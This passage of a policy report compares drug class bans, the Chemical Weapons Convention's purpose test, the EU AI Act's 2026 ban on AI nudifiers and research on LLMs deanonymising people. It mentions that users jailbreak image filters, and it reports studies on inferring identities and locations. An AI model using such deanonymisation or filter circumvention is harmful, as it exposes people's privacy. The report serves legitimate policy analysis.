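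*Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar rise in cocaine and ecstasy deaths, and notes that cocaine became cheaper and purer over the same period. It also cites earlier research in which mephedrone users mostly took it alongside cocaine and ecstasy. People already taking mephedrone with those drugs would not have needed to switch to them.

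### Banning a chemical family

Legislators have tried to end the cycle of bans and substitutes with class bans, which describe a family of molecules and outlaw every member, including those nobody has made yet.

In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily placed a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, the strictest category. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* made the placement permanent on 16 July 2025. The class contains thousands of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The attorney general may publish a list of them, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed. Fentanyl itself stays in Schedule II because doctors use it for pain.

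Proof is fairly simple under a class ban because a chemist identifies the molecule and checks it against the definition, and nobody has to show what it does to people. This leaves a defendant little room to argue that the law is vague. But because the definition ignores effects, the ban may cover inactive members of the class, since the effects of many are unknown, and it misses dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. A 2019 bill would instead have listed all drugs that act on the body's main opioid receptor, which is closer to a function-based definition. That group includes morphine, so Congress would have had to find a way to still allow ordinary painkillers.

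The temporary order seems to have curbed the substances it covered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that police encounters with them had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. But American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly because of illegally made fentanyl. Traffickers already selling fentanyl illegally had little need for an unlisted variant.

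China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in May 2019. Since 2019, nitazenes, a separate family of opioids, have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives among the new opioids in Europe. Ten countries detected more than 50,000 tablets containing nitazenes in 2024, up from 23,000 in 2023 and 380 in 2022. Reuters reported 195 deaths linked to nitazenes in England and Wales in 2024, almost four times as many as in 2023.

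*Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, an Australian study of coroners' cases, says that researchers have associated the American and Chinese class bans with the rise of opioids outside the fentanyl family. Nitazenes were already available to anyone who needed an opioid that no class ban covered, because a Swiss company had first made them in the late 1950s while looking for a safer painkiller than morphine. The bans may not be the only cause, since Rock and colleagues also mention a reduced supply of heroin from Afghanistan.

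China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. EUDA considers the ban the likely reason for growing reports of another family, the orphines. The ban can't be the whole explanation, because European authorities had already recorded more than 5 kilograms of orphine powder in 2024, compared with 7 kilograms of nitazene powder. Producers may have seen the ban coming, or they may have been trying out orphines anyway.

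Synthetic cannabinoids can be used to compare listing molecules one at a time with banning the whole class. China listed the drug in the first row below in 2018, and its 2021 class ban covered the other three. The figures, from Rock and colleagues, are for detections of each drug in deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

| Synthetic cannabinoid | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
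| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5F-ADB | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

When China banned one drug, others replaced it within a year. After China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class, detections of all synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022, and three of those 14 were of compounds outside the class definition. The effect may not last, because the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) sees signs that production has moved to Europe, where Dutch authorities seized over 107 kilograms of MDMB-4en-PINACA powder in 2024.

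All four drugs were illegal to sell in Britain for the whole period, so the replacements on the British market followed changes in Chinese law. A factory that exports whatever its own government permits will change its product when that government changes what it permits, but it has much less reason to respond to British law.

### Asking whether a drug is substantially similar

Since 1986, the United States' analogue law has treated a substance intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if it is substantially similar to a drug in Schedule I or II. The Congressional Research Service summarises the test as similarity in effect or in chemical composition, but most federal courts have required both a similar structure and an effect that is similar, or that the seller claims or intends to be similar.

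The US Federal Analogue Act covers a new relative of a listed drug on the day it goes on sale. The law is hard to apply at trial because chemists have no agreed measure of "substantially similar". Each side can call an expert, and one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next jury. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to a particular drug after scientists disagreed about its structure. Other courts have generally upheld the law.

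In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about a supplier of "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the supplier knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had the features that made it an analogue. The Court thought this requirement also reduced any vagueness in the law, since a person who knows those facts has fair warning.

The analogue law came long before the modern trade in new drugs, so there are no before-and-after figures for sales and use like those for mephedrone. Until 2018 it was the only federal control on fentanyl-related drugs that had not been scheduled individually, and they spread despite it. The DEA has said that controlling these drugs as analogues can be less effective than scheduling them.

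### Britain's ban by effect on the mind

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is a function-based ban that covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition would otherwise cover even tea, so the act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, as well as drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. Making, selling and importing banned substances are crimes, but possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody.

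Open sales of these drugs collapsed. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling them and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Of 104 British websites selling them, 68 shut or removed the products when the act came in, and 17 said they were moving elsewhere in the EU. Street dealers took over much of the remaining business. An Edinburgh charity reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoid had risen from £7 to £12 over three years, and that of a gram of stimulant from £10 to £30.

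The Home Office review shows that use and harm changed much less evenly:

| Measure | Before the act | After the act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| Adults who had used nitrous oxide in the past year, England and Wales | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.4% (2016/17) |
| Calls to the national poisons service about new substances | 464 (year to May 2016) | 143 (year to May 2017) |
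| Deaths involving new substances, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths involving new substances, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |
| Adults in treatment for new substances in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |

The fall in use came from people who also took other illegal drugs. Their use of new substances fell from 7.7% to 4.2%, while everyone else's stayed at 0.1%. The Home Office infers that price and availability mattered more than a reluctance to break the law, which is plausible because these people were already breaking it. However, the survey covers households, so it largely misses homeless people and prisoners, whose use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high. As in the numerical model at the start of this report, the ban reduced use most among people with a weak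 attachment to the product.

Some of the improvement began before the act. Calls to the poisons service had dropped from 669 to 464 the year before, when police and trading standards officers were closing shops under other laws.

The most troubling figures come from Scotland, where the sedative etizolam accounted for most of the increase in deaths, with 100 deaths in the first year and 259 in the second. Britain did not schedule etizolam by name until June 2017, so the rise took place under the ban by effect, which dealers ignored. Most of the people who died had also taken drugs such as heroin or methadone, so users were often adding etizolam to illegal drugs rather than replacing them with it.

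The act was also meant to end the "cat and mouse" game with new molecules, but the Home Office concluded that it had not. Its testing programme found eight substances new to Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. A producer who sells to many countries still gains by avoiding their lists of banned drugs, and even within Britain an unscheduled drug carries lighter penalties than a scheduled one.

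### Proving an effect in court

Under the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, prosecutors must prove that a substance can affect the mind. A laboratory first matches the sample to a reference standard. If government scientists have already tested that compound, they supply statements and expert evidence. If they haven't, the police must decide whether the case justifies commissioning tests. There were 215 prosecutions under the act in England and Wales in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act, though the older law covers far more drugs and makes possession a crime.

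Hospitals use nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, as an anaesthetic, so some defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine and fell outside the definition. In *R v Chapman and Others* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that whether the gas was a medicine depended on the particular product. Canisters that were not made for medical use and were sold purely for recreation were not medicines, so they could be unlawful even though hospitals could lawfully use the same gas.

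Other defendants argued that the gas was not psychoactive as the act defined the term, but the Court of Appeal ruled in *R v Rochester* (2018) that it was. The government had treated "poppers" as outside the act after its scientific advisers said that they affect the brain only indirectly. *Rochester* cast doubt on the distinction between direct and indirect effects. The definition by effect thus left sellers of poppers, a long-established product, unsure whether they were committing a crime.

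The convictions did not reduce use of nitrous oxide, at least in the first two years. In November 2023 the government listed the gas by name under the Misuse of Drugs Act, which made it an offence to possess it for recreation. This older, technique-based law was useful because it covered users as well as sellers, and because courts no longer had to consider how the gas affects the mind.

### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

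The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines its ban separately from its list of chemicals. It forbids members to develop, make, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons. Its definition of these weapons covers all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

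Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It resembles a function-based definition, but it depends on what the holder intends to do. Water companies, for example, use huge amounts of chlorine, which no schedule of the convention lists. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on towns, and in that use it was a chemical weapon.

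The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals, and its annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules determine what governments must declare and where inspectors look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for a few purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses, and companies that handle them above set amounts must report it and may be inspected.

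In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter by smearing a Novichok nerve agent on a door handle. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the agent, and an ordinary drug law, which bans only listed substances, would not have covered it. It was still an illegal weapon under the convention, which bans any toxic chemical intended for a purpose it does not permit.

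The treaty's members added the agent to its schedules after the attack. In November 2019 they adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia, which denies responsibility for the attack. These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty began, and they took effect in June 2020. Most of the new entries describe groups of related chemicals, much as a class ban does. The agents were already banned as weapons, but listing them required countries to declare any facility that makes them, limited how much countries may hold, restricted transfers and gave inspectors a right to check.

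Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. An unlisted relative had appeared almost as soon as the list changed, as it might in a drug market. Here, though, being unlisted gave no legal advantage, except that the agent fell outside the routine duty to declare scheduled chemicals.

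A purpose test can also be too wide when a national court applies it. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car and front door of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the convention, whose words seemed plainly to cover her conduct. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant to make a local assault a chemical weapons offence.

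The purposes permitted by the Chemical Weapons Convention also need interpretation. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the convention allows. Members did not decide until December 2021, by majority vote, that using such aerosols for law enforcement is inconsistent with the convention.

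The larger weakness of a purpose test is that inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is for by examining it and have to infer its purpose from other evidence. If a pesticide company buys enough of an ingredient to make 500 tonnes of product a year but sells only 300 tonnes, inspectors will want to know where the rest went. The treaty therefore refers to types and quantities as well as intentions. Without declarations, site visits and samples, a government could claim that almost any stockpile was for research or industry, and its neighbours could not test the claim.

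Inspectors mainly check what governments declare. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. The Salisbury attack came less than six months later. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, declared or not, in another member's territory, but no government asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

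## The European Union's ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The new ban depends on what the software produces, whereas the Act's ban on emotion inference depends, in the Commission's reading, on what data the software analyses. The new ban therefore applies in the same way whether a user uploads a photograph, types a celebrity's name or supplies a recording of someone's voice. It covers "nudifier" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude, as well as general image generators and chatbots.

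### From the Grok controversy to the regulation

Nudifier apps had been spreading for years, but Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the largest wave of public attention to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real women and girls, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. A Commission spokesperson called the content "clearly illegal".

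Existing EU law dealt mostly with what people did with non-consensual sexual images after they were made. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, pointed out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mainly addresses how the images spread. They supported a ban on the systems that make the images.

Legislators could add the ban to an existing bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. The Commission's proposal contained no such ban. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026. Parliament included a similar ban in its position. The Council's version covered nudifier apps and child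 sexual abuse material, while Parliament's concentrated on intimate images made without consent.

Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May (EDRi, *The AI Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release), and the Council approved it on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies until 2 December to adapt their systems.

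### The forbidden output

The regulation adds two points to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers output that meets all of these conditions:

- It is an image, a video, an audio recording or similar material.
- It is realistic.
- It shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activities.
- That person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to it.

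The consent must be for "that generation or manipulation", so someone who agrees to one picture has not agreed to the next.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The ban applies regardless of consent, and the child need not be an identifiable person, so it also covers wholly synthetic material. An exception applies where national law gives someone a right to make the material. Recital 13 mentions police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

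Paragraph 1b narrows point (ba) for edits to existing intimate pictures. An edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. A photographer can therefore use AI to brighten a nude portrait or replace its background without asking the sitter for new, explicit consent.

### When a provider or a user breaks the ban

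Many general image models can produce forbidden output if someone tries hard enough, so paragraph 1a sets further conditions. For a provider, meaning whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name, they amount to four questions:

1. Is making this material the system's intended purpose? The Act infers the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the answer is yes, the ban applies.
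2. If not, do the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"? A single freak image that nobody can obtain again would not be enough.
3. Can users obtain it without "significant technical modification"?
4. Does the system lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that would reliably prevent the material and correct misuse?

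A provider who did not intend the output breaks the ban only if the answers to the last three questions are all yes.

| System | Does its provider break the ban? |
| --- | --- |
| Dedicated nudifier app | Yes, unless it reliably establishes that the person in the picture consents |
| General image model with filters | Not if the filters are adequate |
| The same model without filters | Yes, if users can repeatedly get the material from it |
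| Open-weight model that a user alters | Depends on how much work the alteration takes and what safeguards it had |

The exception for a dedicated app comes from Recital 12, under which such an app should have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox for the user would probably not be enough, because the user is usually not that person.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run and change it. The Act exempts many open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5. If the safety filter is a separate program that users can switch off with one setting, the original developer could be liable, because switching it off is hardly a significant technical modification. The developer has a much better defence if users must retrain the model on thousands of new pictures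 to make the banned images. The regulation doesn't specify which changes between these two cases count as significant.

Köver explains that someone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it. This clearly covers a person who then offers the altered model to the public. A developer who publishes only the weights might argue that the ban does not apply, because Article 5 bans AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. But Recital 12 expressly mentions open-source releases, which suggests that legislators did not mean to exempt them.

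Deployers, the Act's word for those who use a system professionally, break the ban only if they use the system to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that designs shoe adverts with a badly filtered model does not breach the ban if the model accidentally produces a nude of a real person. The agency's supplier may still be liable for the missing filters.

A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer under the AI Act, because the Act excludes purely personal use. He may be committing a crime under national law, but the Act's ban affects him only by making the tool harder to find. If he first alters an open model himself, however, a prosecutor could argue that he has become a provider, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

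### Adequate safeguards as part of the definition

According to Recital 12, providers may still develop systems that are technically able to generate non-consensual sexual images. The same capability is needed to generate a nude image of a fictional person. For a general-purpose model, the ban therefore depends heavily on the quality of the model's safeguards.

The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. This is a lower standard than the article's, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" such output.

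The difference could matter a great deal for a popular service. If users make a million forbidden requests in a month, filters that stop 99% of them let through 10,000 images, and filters that stop 99.9% let through 1,000. Both sets of filters reduce the likelihood of generating such images, but the regulation doesn't specify what percentage of requests a provider's filters must stop.

A test tied to the state of the art can become stricter without any change in the law, which is an advantage over a fixed list of measures. If competitors develop much better filters by 2028, a provider still using those of 2026 may fall below the standard. The drawback is that providers have less certainty about what they must do, because the text doesn't specify the required level of protection.

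Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get around the blocks. Under Recital 12, a provider must account for circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification, and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A provider that has just learned of a new way around its filters is therefore in a better position than one that has ignored reports of it for a month.

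Correction is harder after an open release because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recital accounts for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. It doesn't explicitly make a similar allowance for preventive measures, so a developer planning an open release has good reason to put most of the effort into safeguards beforehand.

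### Other techniques and images just outside the ban

The ban applies regardless of a system's model architecture. If a completely different kind of network replaced today's image generators, legislators would not need to amend the text, whereas governments amend their lists of banned drugs when a new drug replaces a listed one.

The main technical limit left in the definition is that it covers only AI systems. Retouching a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software is therefore outside the ban, even if it is a crime. But hand editing takes skill and time, so it is a poor substitute for an app that children can use.

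Face swapping is a closer substitute, and paragraph 1b leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers it. Suppose an app puts a woman's face on the body of a performer in an existing pornographic video. The video becomes no more explicit, so the provider could argue that the app has not "manipulated" it in the legal sense. This argument is probably weak, because the ban also covers generating, and the app has produced a realistic sexual video of a woman who had not appeared in one before. A sentence in the regulation about changing who is depicted would have removed the doubt.

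A larger gap is that Recital 12 leaves out realistic, partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. In January many users of X had asked Grok to put women in bikinis. Many of those pictures would be lawful under the new ban, even though they were part of the controversy that led to it. An app that removes its nude setting could keep an underwear setting, which may be enough for a user who wants to humiliate someone. To ban these pictures too, legislators would have had to distinguish them from the virtual fitting rooms of clothing shops, which the recital protects.

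The word "realistic" excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies from the ban. Recital 12 prevents some easy evasions by not requiring a believable setting, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon is still realistic, or a body or voice that fully matches the real person's. A user could switch to a drawn style, but the picture would be less useful for convincing others that it is genuine.

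"Identifiable" is harder to apply because the new provisions don't define it. Point (ba) doesn't cover a picture of an invented person, and presumably doesn't cover a headless body that nobody could recognise. If the same body has a distinctive tattoo, friends might recognise it. Filtering is even harder, because the filter has to determine whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real person. A cautious provider may block sexual edits of all lifelike faces, including invented ones.

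### Objections from EDRi

In June 2026, EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, jointly urged Parliament and the Council to reject the whole package. They accepted that the harms were severe but feared that a broad ban would lead companies to filter too much and would affect consensual adult expression, sex workers, sexual health information and security research.

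EDRi also objects that the ban emphasises body parts and identifiability when the real issue for adults is consent. The final text does make the absence of consent a condition, so the objection is stronger as a prediction of how providers are likely to filter requests. A general chatbot can recognise a request for nudity far more easily than it can check whether the person in a photograph agreed. Its provider loses little by refusing all such requests, so an adult who wants to edit her own pictures may find no mainstream service that will do it.

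The groups argued that a provider should not be liable simply because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system, meaning trick it into ignoring its restrictions. Under the regulation, a jailbreak alone does not put a provider in breach, but failing to prepare for a foreseeable one might.

EDRi objects that legislators bypassed Article 112 of the AI Act, which already provided for yearly reviews of the banned practices, with public consultation. The Commission's review did find a potential regulatory gap concerning systems of this kind, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026). The review process might therefore have led to a similar ban, probably later and perhaps with fewer doubtful phrases.

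The groups also pointed out that companies in the EU can still develop systems that they are banned from selling there and offer them elsewhere. A Berlin firm might stop offering its nudifier to European customers but keep serving American ones. Whether the ban protected someone would then depend on where the tool's users are.

### A British offence aimed at tools

Britain has taken a narrower approach to software that makes child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating such material. In December 2025 the government also promised to outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools.

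The British wording resembles the EU's test of intended purpose but has no equivalent of the test for foreseeable output and poor safeguards. A company that releases a general image model with careless filters has not made or adapted it for abuse, so it would not commit this offence, though it could break the EU's ban. The British offence applies more clearly to a man who retrains an open model on his own computer to produce abuse images. He has adapted the tool, and possessing it is a crime, so police who find it on his laptop needn't show that he supplied it to anyone or made any images with it.

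The British test probably makes proof easier when someone has built a specialised tool, because the training files and advertisements may show its purpose. It is much less effective in a case like Grok's, where the tool was a general chatbot with a new editing feature.

### The first days of enforcement

The new ban carries the same maximum fines as the rest of Article 5, but the authorities that must enforce it are unevenly prepared. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act. Austria's Green party complained on the day the ban took effect that Austria had yet to name a competent authority (Grüne, 2026).

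The Commission published draft guidelines the same day and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they had final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard. It also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

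*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the only one that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. The AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU that offer their systems there, so being based abroad does not exempt the remaining sites. Any that lack adequate safeguards are breaking the ban, and their users have no need to look for a substitute.

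Even successful action against those sites would not reach some of the trade around them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. More common were what they call gateway sites, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier. They found these for 22 members. A gateway generates no images itself, so it is doubtful that the ban covers it. The researchers want the rules to cover gateways and the misuse of open-weight models, and to give payment companies, web hosts and app stores duties of their own.

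At least two of the websites that Mantzarlis examined sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A website that offers undressing as a service is the provider of that service, whoever trained the model. If the website were closed, another operator could build a replacement from the same weights.

Inspectors will also have trouble testing the sites. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm that they have consent. To avoid undressing a real person, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a lifelike picture of someone who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban doesn't cover nudes of invented adults, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a picture of a real woman. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to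 how the sites process pictures, or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that volunteers donate.

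## Identifying people with general-purpose models and no biometric data

The European Union's ban on sexual deepfakes depends on what a picture shows. Identifying a stranger can't be recognised from the output in the same way, because the output is only a name or an address, and chatbots often give those out for harmless reasons. Developers of general-purpose models therefore began by restricting a technique, training their models not to name people from their faces. But the same models can sometimes work out who someone is from their writing, or where they have been from their photographs.

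### Rules against naming people in pictures

OpenAI added image analysis to GPT-4 in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the feature, the model refuses to say who is in a picture or whether two pictures show the same person. It refused more than 98% of the time in the company's tests on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees. OpenAI's reasons were privacy, the laws on analysing faces and the risk of bias. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that the company was worried specifically about places, such as Illinois, that require consent to use biometric data.

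Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had limited GPT-4 to identifying public figures, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*. The September system card has no such exception, and leaves open whether a model should recognise someone like the mathematician Alan Turing. An exception would need a definition of a public figure, which might or might not include a small-town councillor or a woman in one viral video.

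Blind users lost the most. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing GPT-4 through the app Be My Eyes, and many wanted to know what the people around them looked like. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes explained that OpenAI's software might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions. Be My Eyes called this frustrating, but stressed that it was asking for descriptions, not names. OpenAI agreed to work on describing faces in the app without identifying anyone, and hoped to "someday" find a way to let blind users identify people.

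Anthropic had a similar rule for its Claude models. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's standing instructions, which told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind" and never to name anyone in a picture that contained a face, although it could discuss a person whom the user had named. The two instructions don't quite match, because a face-blind person can still read a name badge. The first would let Claude name a conference speaker from her badge, but the second would not.

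OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain both technique-based and function-based rules. Customers may not build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or carry out real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The second rule resembles the AI Act's ban on live identification but applies to everyone, whereas the Act's ban applies only to law enforcement, as OpenAI explains in its guidance for customers. A much wider clause forbids attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. It isn't limited to any type of input, so it covers a profile built from forum posts. The rule on inferring emotions at work doesn't mention biometric data either, so it would cover the chat scoring that the European Commission leaves outside the Act's ban.

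Police and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval, and the company may grant other partners exceptions case by case. The policies contain no standing exception for journalists, blind users or pictures of public figures. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, had a rule for American police that was more specific to faces. Its 2024 terms barred them from using the service for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update.

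### Personal details and names from written posts

An online complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably reveals where the writer lives. GPT-4 placed the writer of such a comment in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early study of what language models can infer about people from their ordinary writing, gives this example.

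The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and had nine models guess up to eight attributes of each user, such as age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times faster. However, a guess counted as correct if it matched the researchers' own label, which they chose by reading the profile, with web searches allowed for difficult cases. Any mistake that the researchers and the model shared was therefore scored as correct.

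After a commercial tool removed obvious clues such as place names, ages and employers from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

A few attributes can narrow the possibilities quickly. In a city of a million people, about 500,000 are women, and perhaps 6,000 of those are 47 years old. If one in a hundred of them is a teacher, 60 candidates remain, and a remark about a daughter's swimming club might leave only one or two.

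Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could identify people by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own pages on the professional network LinkedIn. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

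Those users had never tried to hide, which probably made them easier to find. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model correctly identified nine of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, as far as the team could tell by checking the matches by hand.

The team also ran larger tests in which the software had to find a person's account among thousands. It measured recall, the share of people the software correctly matched, and precision, the share of the software's guesses that were right. The software can abstain when a match is uncertain, which raises precision and lowers recall. The older method in the table adapts a well-known technique that linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles.

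| Matching task | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One person's Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The film test was hard because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both, so people who post a lot are much easier to find.

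In all three tests, every person had a matching account somewhere among the candidates. A real search may look for an account that doesn't exist, and any guess is then wrong. Lermen and colleagues write the precision as

Precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of people who have a match, *T* is the recall, *M* is the share of matchable people whom the software pairs with the wrong account, and *F* is how often it guesses when no match exists. Suppose *T* is 45%, *M* is 0.5% and *F* is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is about 99%. If only one person in a hundred has one, it falls to 31%, and most of the people whom the software names are the wrong ones.

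An attacker can reduce these errors by accepting only the most confident matches. In the Reddit test with the one-year gap, the researchers estimated that the software could keep 90% precision even if just one person in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of those people.

### Where someone took a photograph

In 2023 OpenAI flagged as a privacy risk that models could work out where a photograph was taken, but reported that GPT-4 could usually get no closer than the city. Newer models often do better. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of the task, using 500 photographs from California that included staged selfies and pictures of private homes. The people got within 564 metres for 6.0% of the pictures, GPT-5 for 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%. Anthropic's Claude models gave a usable address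 for less than a quarter of the pictures, which may reflect caution as much as inability. The study shows that a model can help an ordinary person, but it had no expert group, so it can't show whether a model beats a skilled investigator.

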